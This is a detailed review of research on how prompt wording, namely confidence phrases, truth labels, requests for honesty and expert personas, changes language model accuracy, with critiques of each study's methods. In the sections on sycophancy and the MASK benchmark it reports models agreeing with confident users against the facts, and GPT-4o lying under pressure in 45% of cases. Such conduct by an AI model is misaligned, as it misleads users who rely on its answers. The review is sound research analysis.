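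To explain the drop at 100%, they read 100 examples of "100%" from the Pile, half from question posts and half from answer posts. Only 3 expressed complete certainty. In 44, the writer negated the figure, and about half of those were admissions of doubt such as "I'm not 100% sure". This shows that people seldom use the number literally. But the prompts contained no "not", and an ideal predictor would distinguish "I'm 100% sure" from "I'm not 100% sure". The relevant writers are the few who claim complete certainty without qualification, and three examples are too few to show how often they are right.

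### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a test that repeats all fifty phrases on current models. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) compares phrases of certainty and uncertainty on two sets of questions, but it uses text-davinci-003, which Zhou and colleagues had already tested.

The closest successor to the 2023 experiment is *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026), which tested 18 expressions adapted from it on ten instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. Each prompt had the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", so the right answer was always yes, even for the half of the 1,000 statements that were false.

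The models confirmed beliefs in true statements much more often than beliefs in false ones. The gap was 49 points for "am certain" and 50 for "vaguely remember", so the strength of the phrase made almost no difference to it. Stating confidence as a percentage produced a drop in accuracy like the one in 2023. From 0% to 80% confidence, the five largest models were at least 73% accurate. At 100%, their accuracy fell by between 18% and 48% on false statements and by less than 5% on true ones.

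Nguyen and Salim describe this as consistent with the earlier finding, but the two drops mean different things. A wrong answer in 2023 meant that the model had failed to name the right city or person, whereas a wrong answer in 2026 often meant that it had recognized a statement as false and answered whether it was true instead of whether the user believed it. Adding an instruction not to check facts raised accuracy on false statements from 48% to 81%, averaged over four expressions of belief. The 2026 result is evidence about how chat models interpret a question, and it doesn't show that confident phrases make them less accurate.

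Other recent tests concern sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. *Phare* (2025) gave 17 models false or controversial claims in three tones, from "Could it be true that" to "I firmly believe that". The tone significantly affected ten of them, and a more confident user reduced their accuracy in rejecting the claims by up to 15%. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) uses sentences such as "I am very sure that the answer is X". It cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which the user's opinion could override what the model had learned, whether or not the user claimed expertise.

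In these tests, the user has already supplied an answer, and the model may repeat it. In the trivia experiment, the prompt stopped before the answer, so the model had nothing to agree with. Confident wording can do harm in both cases, but for different reasons, and only the trivia experiment bears on which kinds of documents a language model continues. For a chat assistant, the practical lesson is only that users who aren't sure of an answer shouldn't present it as established.

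### Calling a statement true

Nobody seems to have published a test of the words "this is a true account" either. The nearest experiment is by Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*. They present a model with the same statement after two different openings, one that describes factual statements and one that describes non-factual ones, and calculate

$$\log P(\text{statement} \mid \text{factual opening}) - \log P(\text{statement} \mid \text{non-factual opening})$$

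A positive result means that the model assigns the statement a higher probability after the first opening. A statement can be probable merely because it is short or uses common words, but these effects are roughly the same after both openings, so the subtraction mostly cancels them and leaves the part that depends on the label. Srey and colleagues divide the scores by the number of tokens and average them over five differently worded pairs of openings.

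The test used 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. Given one true and one false statement in English, the score ranked the true one higher 78% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Ranking the statements by their probability without a label was right 73% of the time. Across all eight languages, the averages were 69% with labels and 64% without, and the labelled score reached only 58% for Hindi and 60% for Thai. The labels therefore improved accuracy by about 5 percentage points on average.

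This suggests that describing a statement as factual or non-factual at the start of a prompt has some effect in the right direction. It doesn't show that calling a text true makes it more accurate, because the score depends on the difference between the two openings. The non-factual opening could be making false statements more probable while the factual opening does nothing. Measuring the probabilities with a neutral opening as well would show the effect of each.

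A label before one isolated statement also differs from a sentence that begins a story. Such labels appear in quizzes, fact-checks and exercises, where people sort statements into true and false and usually do so correctly. Some memoirs and ghost stories open instead with "This is a true account". The method needs only the model's probabilities, so researchers could use it to test that sentence on a base model. They would compare the probabilities of accurate and invented accounts of the same events after that sentence and after a neutral one.

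### Asking for the truth

Asking a model to be truthful makes no claim about the text, but in an early experiment the request was part of a story. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. They tried six prompts on the largest GPT-3, the base model that Zhou and colleagues later used.

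The most careful prompt, called "helpful", describes a Professor Smith who has received instructions to take each question literally, research it carefully, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. It then gives the professor's answers to six sample questions. The default prompt contains the same six questions and answers without the professor. To a base model, the "helpful" prompt is a short story about someone who received instructions, and the model predicts what that person would answer next.

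Lin and colleagues judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" was always true but not informative. The last column below shows the share of informative answers that were also true.

| Prompt for GPT-3 | True | Informative | Both | True, among informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers by a conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% | 11% |
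| Six trivia answers (the default) | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |
| The question alone | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% | 25% |
| A blog post | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| A chat between two internet users | 47.5% | 75.0% | 23.3% | 31% |
| Professor Smith | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% | 34% |

Professor Smith's instructions raised the share of true answers from 20% to 58%. But the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%, still below the 23% with no prompt. Most of the gain in true answers came from questions that GPT-3 now declined to answer. For example, it replied "I have no comment" to the earlier question about investments with no risk.

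Declining to answer can be useful if the model does so mainly where it would have been wrong. This happened to some extent, as the share of informative answers that were true rose from 19% to 34% (last column). But the chat prompt reached 31% with no instruction, professor or sample answers, only two users with names like Alex1083. This makes it harder to credit the gain to the words about avoiding myths.

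The default prompt was also at a disadvantage because Lin and colleagues wrote 437 of the questions by trying them on GPT-3 with that prompt and discarding any that it consistently answered correctly. On the other 380 questions, a graded truth score was 0.28 for the default prompt and 0.60 for the professor, a somewhat smaller but still large gap. The professor's passage combines a title, an instruction and permission to say nothing, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered. The permission seems likely to account for most of the gap, since the professor prompt produced many more uninformative answers.

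These results are now mainly of historical interest. According to *HalluLens* (2025), researchers now rarely use the automatic judge for TruthfulQA because OpenAI has withdrawn the base model behind it. TruthfulQA also became known for the finding that larger models were less truthful, but even larger models have since reversed that trend.

### Honest and accurate

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) report that reversal in *The MASK Benchmark*. They argue that tests like TruthfulQA measure accuracy even when people describe them as tests of honesty. They call a model inaccurate if what it believes is false, and dishonest if it tries to mislead by stating something other than what it believes. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, so they treat the answer a model consistently gives to a neutral question as its belief.

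Each of their 1,500 examples pressures a model to say something false about a checkable fact, for instance by asking it to write a press statement for an organisation that would benefit from the falsehood. They then compare the answer with the one the model gave without pressure. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training, while honesty tended to fall. GPT-4o held the correct belief in 79% of cases but lied in 45%.

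Ren and colleagues gave two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, an added message asking the assistant to respond "in a way that is honest and truthful". The honesty score rose by 12.2% for the smaller model and 8.8% for the larger one, which they regard as a real but insufficient improvement. The score is the share of cases in which the model did not lie. An evasive reply doesn't count as a lie, so some of the gain may come from evasions rather than true answers.

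MASK establishes a model's beliefs with neutral questions that don't include the request, so the request could not have improved accuracy as MASK measures it. Llama-2-7B held the correct belief in only 34% of cases, so even if it became perfectly honest, it would state many things that are false.

When a question is ordinary and nothing encourages a false answer, the model's answer is its belief by this definition, so there is no dishonesty for a request for honesty to correct. The request could still change how carefully the model answers or how often it declines, but MASK doesn't measure either effect. It is most likely to help when something else in the prompt, such as a role to play or a client to please, gives the model a reason to answer falsely.

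## Expert-persona prompts on questions with checkable answers

Researchers have often tested expert-persona prompts, such as "You are an expert in biology", by comparing a model's accuracy on exam questions or arithmetic problems with and without the prompt. Early studies reported large gains. Later studies used more models and stricter comparisons, and found that expert roles changed accuracy little on average and sometimes lowered it.

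### Early reports of large gains

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertPrompting*, had GPT-3.5 describe a suitable expert for each of 52,000 requests, then answer the request with that description at the top of the prompt. GPT-4 compared the expert and ordinary answers on a random sample of 500 requests, and preferred the expert answer 48.5% of the time and the ordinary answer 23% of the time.

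Nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The expert answers were also 28% longer (138 words against 108), which may have impressed the judge. A fixed line telling the model to imagine it was an expert in the relevant field barely changed the length.

Their published example suggests that the longer descriptions also told the model what to cover. For a request to describe the structure of an atom, the description presents a physicist who knows about the nucleus, the electron shells, and the electromagnetic and nuclear forces. The model's answer ended with the electromagnetic and strong nuclear forces, which the ordinary answer didn't mention. Because the description partly outlined a good answer, the result doesn't show what the claim of expertise did by itself.

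In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tested whether expert roles improve accuracy on 750 reasoning questions, which they picked by hand because published tests contained many faulty ones. Across six chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the expert role raised accuracy by an average of 1 point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). The paper calls this improvement significant, evidently by mistake, since the researchers then say they couldn't replicate the original claim. The result is still compatible with a true gain of about two points.

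Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, did measure accuracy and reported much larger gains. They told ChatGPT, for example, that it was an excellent maths teacher who always taught problems correctly. Before asking the question, they inserted a reply in which the model accepted the role. Role prompts beat the plain question on 10 of 12 tests and roughly matched it on the other two, where the plain question already scored above 97%.

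The biggest gain, from 23.8% to 84.2%, came on a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several words joined together. Without a role, ChatGPT answered at once and was usually wrong, but in the role of a teacher it worked through the words one at a time. It also didn't write out its steps without a role on two other tests, which involved tracking a series of coin flips or swapped objects. The gains on these three tests average 41 points, compared with about 3 points on the nine tests where ChatGPT already showed its working. The role for the coin test was a coin that always knows which side is up, which isn't really a claim of expertise. Kong and colleagues conclude that a role works as an indirect request to reason step by step.

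They also tried eight roles on two sets of maths problems, AQuA and SVAMP.

| Role given to ChatGPT | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 75.3% |
| Maths teacher | 63.8% | 83.8% |
| Mathematician | 60.2% | 82.3% |
| Police officer | 59.8% | 82.3% |
| Farmer | 59.8% | 82.2% |
| Doctor | 56.3% | 74.4% |
| Writer | 55.5% | 82.0% |
| Careless student | 51.6% | 68.7% |
| Maths beginner | 45.3% | 72.9% |

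AQuA has 254 questions, and the mathematician beat the police officer by only one, so most of the mathematician's advantage over no role does not come from mathematical expertise. The maths teacher did better, scoring 63.8%, but that was the best of four wordings Kong and colleagues tried on the same questions, and the simplest wording scored 57.1%. Both incompetent roles scored below no role, so a role can evidently make a chat model worse at something it can do.

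The third early study, *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023), tested Vicuna-13B, an instruction-tuned model, on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The prompts asked the model which answer it would choose if it were, say, a high school computer science expert. It did better as an expert in the question's subject than as an expert in an unrelated field. But the comparison didn't include a prompt with no role, so it can't show whether the right expert role helped or the wrong one hurt. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model scored 50% as the right expert, 45% as the wrong one and 51% with no role. The right role would look useful even though the model did better without it.

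*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used roles to improve performance and found that some of these also lacked a proper control. Some had no comparison without a role, and one had a stronger model process the answers given in a role. Fifteen of the 21 tested only OpenAI's models, often without naming the version. The review also lists TruthfulQA among the papers without a proper control, which seems unfair, since Lin and colleagues tested the question alone.

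### 162 roles on the same exam questions

Zheng, Pei and colleagues ran a much larger test in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023, revised 2024). They tried 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions in 26 subjects. The roles were 112 occupations, such as surgeon and shoemaker, and 50 relationships, such as mother, boss and classmate. They used nine open instruction-tuned models from four families (FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5), with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

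Each role appeared in sentences such as "You are a lawyer" and "You are talking to a lawyer", and the control was the question with no such sentence. Zheng and colleagues estimated the effect of each role with a regression that allowed for differences between models. No role was significantly better than the control, and some were worse for particular models, such as "ecologist" for Mistral. None of the 162 roles had much effect on two of the Qwen models.

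That result is about one role applied to every subject, as a company might do with a fixed opening message. It is weaker evidence about how a lawyer role affects answers to questions on law. Law made up two of the 26 subjects, or about 8% of the questions, so a gain of 5 points on law would have raised the lawyer role's overall score by only 0.4 points. Zheng and colleagues therefore also compared roles that matched the subject of a question with roles that didn't. Matching roles were more accurate by 0.4 points, or one extra correct answer in 250 questions. This small difference was statistically significant because the number of answers was so large.

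Roles with common names did slightly better, as did prompts whose wording resembled the question, but neither feature explained much of the difference between roles. Telling the model who it was talking to worked slightly better than giving it a role.

### When the best role is only luck

Zheng and colleagues also tested what would happen if a user could always pick the best role for each question. They used the marked answers to pick it, so a question counted as correct if any role had produced the right answer. Accuracy rose significantly, but noise alone would give the same result, so the gain doesn't show that each question has an ideal expert for users to find.

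Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gets 60% of questions right and 10% wrong whatever the prompt. On the other 30%, any small change in wording gives it an even chance of the right answer. Every role will then score about 75%. But with 162 roles, at least one is practically certain to get each of those uncertain questions right, so picking the best role for each question afterwards gives 90%. The gain is 15 points, although no role is better than any other. Even if each role had only a 2% chance on some question, at least one of the 162 would succeed 96% of the time.

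If roles had real strengths, those strengths should recur on new questions. Zheng and colleagues tested this by setting aside a fifth of the questions and using the rest to learn which role to choose. One method identified a question's subject, with 78% accuracy, and then used the role that had done best in that subject. Another trained a classifier to predict the best role directly. Most of the methods did only marginally better than picking a role at random, and on the Qwen model they did worse.

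Noise here means that a model's answer may change when "dentist" replaces "surgeon" for reasons unrelated to dentistry, even if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Zheng and colleagues couldn't predict the best role with the methods they tried, but a better method might find a weak pattern.

The meaning of a role does have some effect on accuracy. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared their own set of 162 roles with 30 rewordings of "helpful assistant". Across seven chat models, accuracy varied more between the roles than between the rewordings. Most of the roles with the highest and lowest accuracy were not professions. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 scored 38.6 points lower as a person with a fascist ideology than in its best role. GPT-4 was the least sensitive of the seven, with a gap of 4.6 points between its best and worst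 roles.

They ranked all 193 prompts (the roles, the rewordings and the prompt with no role) by accuracy averaged over the models. The table shows how roles ranked (1 is best) on MMLU questions in their own subject and on MMLU as a whole.

| Subject | No role, in this subject | Matching roles, average rank | Best matching role | Same roles on all of MMLU, average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 2 | 4 | 1 | 75 |
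| Computer science | 22 | 22.7 | 5 | 60.3 |
| Psychology | 3 | 1 | 1 | 56 |
| Health | 1 | 58.6 | 4 | 90.6 |

On MMLU as a whole, the prompt with no role ranked first. Expert roles ranked higher as the questions came closer to their own subject, which fits the small effect of matching that Zheng and colleagues found. The best matching role beat the prompt with no role in three of the four subjects, but in law and computer science that role was again picked after seeing the scores. Only psychology had a single matching role, the psychologist, and it ranked first. Ranks also don't show the size of the differences, so first place may be a fraction of a point ahead of fourth.

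### Experts on 27 tasks

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open instruction-tuned models on 27 tasks totalling 21,575 questions, on subjects from law and history to logic puzzles and competition mathematics. Some prompts used the same expert persona for a whole task, such as "You are an expert in math". For the others, the model Gemma-2-27B wrote personas to suit each question at three levels of specificity. For a question about Crete, the persona might be an expert in history, in ancient history or in Minoan civilisation.

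They argue that an expert role should never do worse than no role. This held on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best. With experts at the middle level of detail, it improved significantly on 37% of tasks and got significantly worse on none. The worst result was Gemma-2-27B with the narrowest experts, which lowered its accuracy on six of the 27 tasks (22%) and raised it on three.

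A high rate of "harmless or helpful" tasks is less favourable than it sounds, because tasks with no significant change count as successes. A role that did nothing would score close to 100%. The rate also ignores how large each change was, and whether a loss counts as significant depends on the length of the test. One task consists of 200 logic puzzles. Suppose an expert role changes whether the model is right on 40 of them, 14 for the better and 26 for the worse. Accuracy falls by 6 points, but a split at least that uneven happens by chance about 8% of the time, so the task would count as harmless. On the largest maths task, which has 1,351 questions, a loss of about 2.5 points would count as harm if the same share of answers changed.

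The regression across all models and tasks gives a better idea of the average effect. Narrow and middle-level expert personas produced significant gains over no role, while broad and fixed ones produced slight gains that were not significant. Each extra level of specialisation added about 0.8 points.

The gains from detailed expert descriptions may come from the information they contain about the task rather than from the claim of expertise. To write a narrow description, Gemma-2-27B had to work out what the question was about, and the description passed that on. One of the samples it imitated describes an expert in computing the area of a circle, for a problem about the size of a pizza. Another, for a task where the answer must come from a passage even when the passage contradicts the facts, describes an expert skilled at applying information from such passages "even if it contradicts your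 prior knowledge". That description is an instruction for solving the task, much like the physicist prompt that came with an outline of the atom.

### Names, colours and levels of education

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tested details that should make no difference. They told each model that its name was Alexander or Fatima, for example, or that its favourite colour was green, then recorded the result for the worst of twelve names and the worst of six colours. The largest drops were almost 30 points. The worst name or colour significantly changed performance, usually for the worse, on 14% of tasks (Qwen2.5-3B with colours) to 59% (Llama-3.1-70B with colours and Llama-3.1-8B with names).

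Taking the worst of several results exaggerates harm, just as taking the best of 162 roles exaggerated benefit. If colours had no effect, each would still have about a 2.5% chance of looking significantly harmful on a task, and the chance that at least one of six did would be up to 14%. For twelve names, it would be up to 26%. Qwen's 14% is therefore about what chance could produce, but 59% is far higher. The regression, which doesn't select the worst case, also found that names and colours lowered accuracy on average.

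If "Your name is Larissa" can change a model's score, some of the effect of "You are an expert in law" may come from adding a sentence to the top of the prompt rather than from the claim of expertise. Comparing the expert prompt with a prompt that has no role can't separate these two effects. The 30 rewordings of "helpful assistant" are a better comparison, as neutral sentences of the same length would be.

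Roles with more education tended to score slightly higher, as expected. The roles ranged from an uneducated person to one with a graduate degree, and scores for the two largest models from the Llama and Gemma families followed that order on 51% to 88% of tasks. Scores for smaller models and all the Qwen models mostly did not. On average, each step up in education added 0.7 points, although the graduate role broke the pattern. Luz de Araujo and Roth had earlier found the expected order in MMLU scores averaged across their models.

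Moving the expert from an unrelated field to a related one added 0.2 points, and moving from there to the field that matched the question added another 0.2. The total of 0.4 points is the same as Zheng and colleagues found with different roles and questions.

### Why the studies disagree

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, also reported large gains, of up to 44 points, after testing expert roles on 20 models, from small open ones to GPT-4.1. The best-scoring version used a list of eight roles, including mathematician and physician. They had each open model vote for the most suitable role, and for OpenAI's larger models they used the role that had scored best on GPT-4o-mini.

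The 44-point difference comes from Gemma3-12B on the AQuA problems, where it scored 23% when asked to think step by step and 67% when given an expert role. AQuA questions have five options, so 23% is close to guessing, yet the same model solved 85% of school maths problems in another test when asked to think step by step. A program extracted the answers by looking for a phrase such as "The answer is" and, failing that, for a token in the right format, such as a capital letter from A to E. It could easily have taken a letter from the working as the answer. The low score is therefore probably due more to extraction errors than to weak algebra.

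In other results from the same tables, role prompts lowered accuracy by as much. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the expert role lowered Gemma3-12B from 85% on the plain question to 51%, and Phi4-14B from 73% to 40%. On the school maths problems, where extracting the answer is simpler, four of the five OpenAI models did slightly worse with a role. On AQuA, GPT-4.1 scored 68.5% when it invented its own role and 80.3% on the plain question.

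The main studies differ in what they compared and what they counted.

| Study | Models | Comparison | Measure | Result for expert roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Plain request | GPT-4's preference | Preferred, 48.5% to 23% |
| Kong and colleagues | Mainly GPT-3.5 | Plain question | Correct answers, working allowed | Better on 10 of 12 tests |
| Salewski and colleagues | Vicuna-13B | Experts in other fields | Correct option | Matching experts did better |
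| Vaugrante and colleagues | Six chat models | Plain question | Correct answers, partly checked by hand | 1 point better, not significant |
| Zheng and colleagues | Nine open models | Plain question | Correct option, no working | No role significantly better |
| Luz de Araujo and Roth | Seven chat models | Plain question and 30 rewordings | Correct option | Sometimes better in their own subject, worse overall |
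| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Nine open models | Plain question | Correct answers on 27 tasks | Small average gain from detailed experts |
| Khan and colleagues | 20 models | Plain question, and "think step by step" | Answers extracted by a program | From 44 points better to 34 points worse |

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the model could write out its reasoning. Zheng and colleagues told most of their models to reply with only the option number, so a role could not help by prompting those models to write out their steps. Kong and colleagues let ChatGPT show its working, and found the largest gains from roles where it would otherwise have skipped it. By 2024, models often showed their working unasked. In tests by Vaugrante and colleagues, "Let's think step by step" had no effect on average, so a role that indirectly made the same request would have added little.

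The statistical tests also measured different things. Zheng and colleagues tested each role on questions from all subjects together, which hides a gain in any one subject. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested each task separately, which can reveal gains and losses on particular tasks but also turns up some by chance. Given this difference, their results are compatible. A matching expert persona adds less than a point on average, a description that contains hints about the method can add somewhat more, and the effect on any particular task is hard to predict.

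### What chat models can show about document selection

Every model in the two largest studies, by Zheng's group and by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, was instruction-tuned. Salewski and colleagues chose Vicuna because its developers had trained it to follow users' prompts. A small effect of expert personas on such models' accuracy may reflect how the models handle requests, and it doesn't show how often documents in a corpus are right when they claim expertise.

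The results suggest why the effect is small. Roles lowered accuracy more easily than they raised it. The maths beginner role lowered ChatGPT's accuracy on AQuA by 8 points, while the mathematician role beat the farmer role by less than half a point. We would expect this if developers had already trained the model to answer as well as it could, because it would then have to change its behaviour to act incompetent but not to act expert. Marks and colleagues describe the Assistant as an already competent character that the role replaces or adjusts. A base model doesn't start with such a character, so a claim of expertise could have a larger effect on it, in either direction.

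One remedy that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried was a rule that details irrelevant to the task should not affect the answer. The rule made models with 70 billion parameters or more less sensitive to names and colours, but smaller models did worse with it. This also suggests that instruction-following plays a part.

Exam questions are also a poor test of the harm that advertising might do. A question with four lettered options already looks like an exam, and sales pages rarely have that form. Because the format sets the genre, a claim of expertise can affect the answer only through the link between such claims and accuracy in exam-like text. A base model might therefore show little effect on MMLU even if the same claim made its answer to an open question about ear drops much worse.

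In the review of 21 papers, the clearest test on base models is TruthfulQA's Professor Smith, whose gain came largely from declining to answer.

The newest model in the table's studies is GPT-4.1, so none of them covers the leading models of 2026. Khan and colleagues excluded models trained to reason at length before answering. Those models write out their steps whatever the prompt, so the effect that Kong and colleagues found should be weaker in them. Sensitivity to irrelevant details might persist, since Luz de Araujo and colleagues found no sign that larger models were less affected by it.

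A direct test of document selection would compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version, such as the two published forms of Llama 3.1. Both would receive the same open-ended questions, formatted as articles with bylines. Some bylines would identify the author as an expert in the subject, others as an expert in an unrelated field, and others would give only a name. If the expert byline changed the base model's accuracy but not the tuned model's, that would be evidence that the effect came from document selection rather than from following instructions. The test would need several neutral bylines to show how much the answers vary with wording alone.

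## What expert-persona prompts improve and what they damage

Exam scores measure only accuracy, but an expert persona may also make an answer more detailed, harder to read or less faithful to what the user asked for. Several studies from 2026 scored chat models on qualities like these as well as accuracy, and found that personas improved some and damaged others.

### Eight kinds of task

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested six open models, most of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two were reasoning-distilled, meaning that developers had trained them to imitate the long worked answers of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The personas ranged from one short sentence, such as "You are a mathematician", to a description of about 150 tokens.

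On MMLU, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest persona and 66.3% with the longest. Hu and colleagues tested open-ended answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part requests in eight categories, and had another AI model, Qwen3-32B, score each answer from 1 to 10. With a long persona that matched the category, scores rose in writing, role-play, reasoning, STEM (science and engineering) and extraction (pulling information out of a text). They fell in maths, coding and humanities.

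These figures mostly match Qwen2.5-7B's scores in the full results, so they seem to come from that model alone. The table gives the change for each of the five models in those results when it received the matching persona.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | R1-Qwen-7B (distilled) | R1-Llama-8B (distilled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | +0.10 | -0.15 | -0.60 | -1.35 | -0.25 |
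| Role-play | +0.10 | +1.08 | -1.55 | -0.20 | +0.05 |
| Reasoning | +0.40 | +0.50 | -1.55 | +0.95 | +1.00 |
| Maths | -0.15 | -0.17 | -2.95 | -0.70 | +0.05 |
| Coding | -0.65 | -1.15 | -1.65 | +1.45 | +0.60 |
| Extraction | +0.20 | +1.65 | -2.73 | -0.10 | -0.81 |
| STEM | +0.60 | +0.47 | -0.95 | +0.07 | +0.40 |
| Humanities | -0.85 | -0.33 | -0.65 | -0.47 | +0.70 |
| MMLU (percentage points) | -2.7 | -22.1 | -1.4 | -18.2 | -2.6 |

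Llama's scores follow the reported pattern except in writing, but Mistral's fell in all eight categories, including those where a persona should help most. Each category has only ten requests, so small changes are weak evidence. For example, Qwen's coding score fell by 0.65, but the published margins are ±0.58 without the persona and ±1.0 with it. The drop in MMLU accuracy is the best supported of these results because it occurred in all five models.

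Hu and colleagues then built PRISM, a system that switches on persona-style behaviour only for requests where it seems to help. On Qwen2.5-7B, PRISM scored 73.5 on a combined scale, compared with 71.8 for the plain model and 72.2 for the model given a matching persona every time. MMLU accuracy stayed at its original level, largely because PRISM switched the behaviour on for only about 6% of the exam questions.

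### Whether personas get in the way of recall

Hu and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because models learn facts in pretraining but learn to adapt their tone, format and style during instruction tuning. A persona may put the model into an instruction-following mode that leaves less capacity for recalling facts. If so, an expert persona would make the model worse at recalling the facts the user wanted.

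Some of their results fit this. Longer personas did more damage on MMLU. Among the three ordinary chat models, accuracy fell most in Llama, which they consider the most responsive to instructions of this kind, and least in Mistral. A "Safety Monitor" persona, which should benefit from stronger instruction-following, raised the refusal rate for jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) from 53.2% to 70.9%. But there were only 79 attempts, so the gain is 14 refusals. The persona's description also mentions keeping "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content", which is an instruction to refuse.

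The MMLU results are harder to reconcile with the explanation. Llama's accuracy on social science fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Forgetting facts can't push a model below guessing, so either the persona disturbed the choice of letter in some other way or the test went wrong. Hu and colleagues had no expert persona for social science or for MMLU's group of miscellaneous subjects, and used a description of a helpful assistant instead. In Qwen's full results, the whole loss comes from these two groups. Its accuracy on STEM and humanities, which did have expert personas, was 68.3% and 63.6% with or without them. The paper's main text nevertheless reports a loss in all four groups.

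One of their examples also shows a counting mistake rather than a failure to recall a fact. Asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3, Mistral correctly answered 35/36 without a persona. With the maths persona, it counted nine outcomes below 3, when there is only one.

Hu and colleagues also sort tasks flexibly. They attribute the gain in reasoning to better formatting and the loss in maths to weaker recall and logic, although both tasks need logic. Their case would be stronger if they had sorted the categories before seeing the scores.

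By contrast, every long persona on average raised the reasoning-distilled models' MT-Bench scores in reasoning, coding and STEM, whichever expert it described. The two models' average coding score was 5.4 without a persona, 6.2 across all twelve personas, and 6.4 with the software engineer. The distillation data consisted mainly of such tasks, and Hu and colleagues conclude that any long, structured opening triggers the reasoning that the models practised in distillation. They tested only personas, though, so a long opening on another subject might not work as well. Personas didn't help these models with MMLU, and one model lost 18 points.

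A better test of the recall explanation would compare accuracy when the question follows a persona, a weather report of the same length, or an instruction that describes nobody, such as a request for formal English. If instruction-following competes with recall, the request for formal English should lower accuracy and the weather report should not. Such controls matter because Llama lost 4.4 points on MMLU when Hu and colleagues replaced its default opening message with an empty one. Repeating the test on base models would also help, because the explanation predicts a smaller loss in them.

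Researchers could also use activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find which parts change the answer. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) applies the method to personas based on identity, such as race. Copying values from a run with a neutral persona improved the model's performance. The method could also show whether an expert persona affects the parts that retrieve a fact or only those that turn it into an answer letter.

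### Deeper answers that break the rules

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested larger and newer models in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They searched two collections of real chatbot conversations for requests in which the user had assigned a role, and made a second version of each without the role. They gave both versions the same one to three rules that a program could check, such as a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. Another AI model played the user for up to five turns.

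The program counted an answer as correct only if it followed every rule. Qwen3.5-397B, which also played the user, judged the other qualities with checklists of yes-or-no questions written for each request without reference to the role. The table shows the change in scores with the persona, in percentage points for rule-following and as a percentage of the five-point maximum for the judged qualities.

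| Model | Rules followed | Expert depth | Correctness in the subject | Absence of unsupported detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | -24.5 | +19.8 | +6.1 | -2.45 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | -27.0 | +18.5 | +6.6 | -1.60 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | -27.1 | +19.6 | +8.0 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | -28.9 | +19.3 | +9.1 | -0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | -20.1 | +7.7 | +4.5 | +0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | -17.0 | -0.2 | -4.6 | -0.95 |
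| Gemini 3 Flash | -29.3 | +10.5 | +1.6 | -1.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | -30.1 | +1.0 | +0.5 | -0.84 |

The loss in rule-following is the most reliable of these results, because it appeared in all eight models and did not depend on an AI judge. The models mostly broke rules about the body of the text, such as required or forbidden words and length limits, and less often rules about titles and section labels. One user asked for a pattern to find mentions of a thirteenth-month salary in German text and wanted no commas in the response. Without a persona, the model gave only the pattern. With an "analyst" persona, it added an introduction, notes and examples, which contained four commas. It mentioned the ban but applied it only to the pattern.

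The odds of following a rule were about one eighth as high with a persona as without one. Longer answers have more room for mistakes, but the ratio was about the same after adjusting for answer length, so length explains very little of the difference.

This complicates the explanation that Hu and colleagues proposed. If a persona strengthened instruction-following in general, models should follow a ban on commas better with a persona than without one. Hu and colleagues didn't test explicit rules like this. They relied on an AI judge's ratings of the answers. The two studies are easier to reconcile if a persona mainly strengthens the instruction to play the part, at the expense of other instructions. Ji and colleagues give a similar account, in which the explanations that suit a professional role compete with the user's rules.

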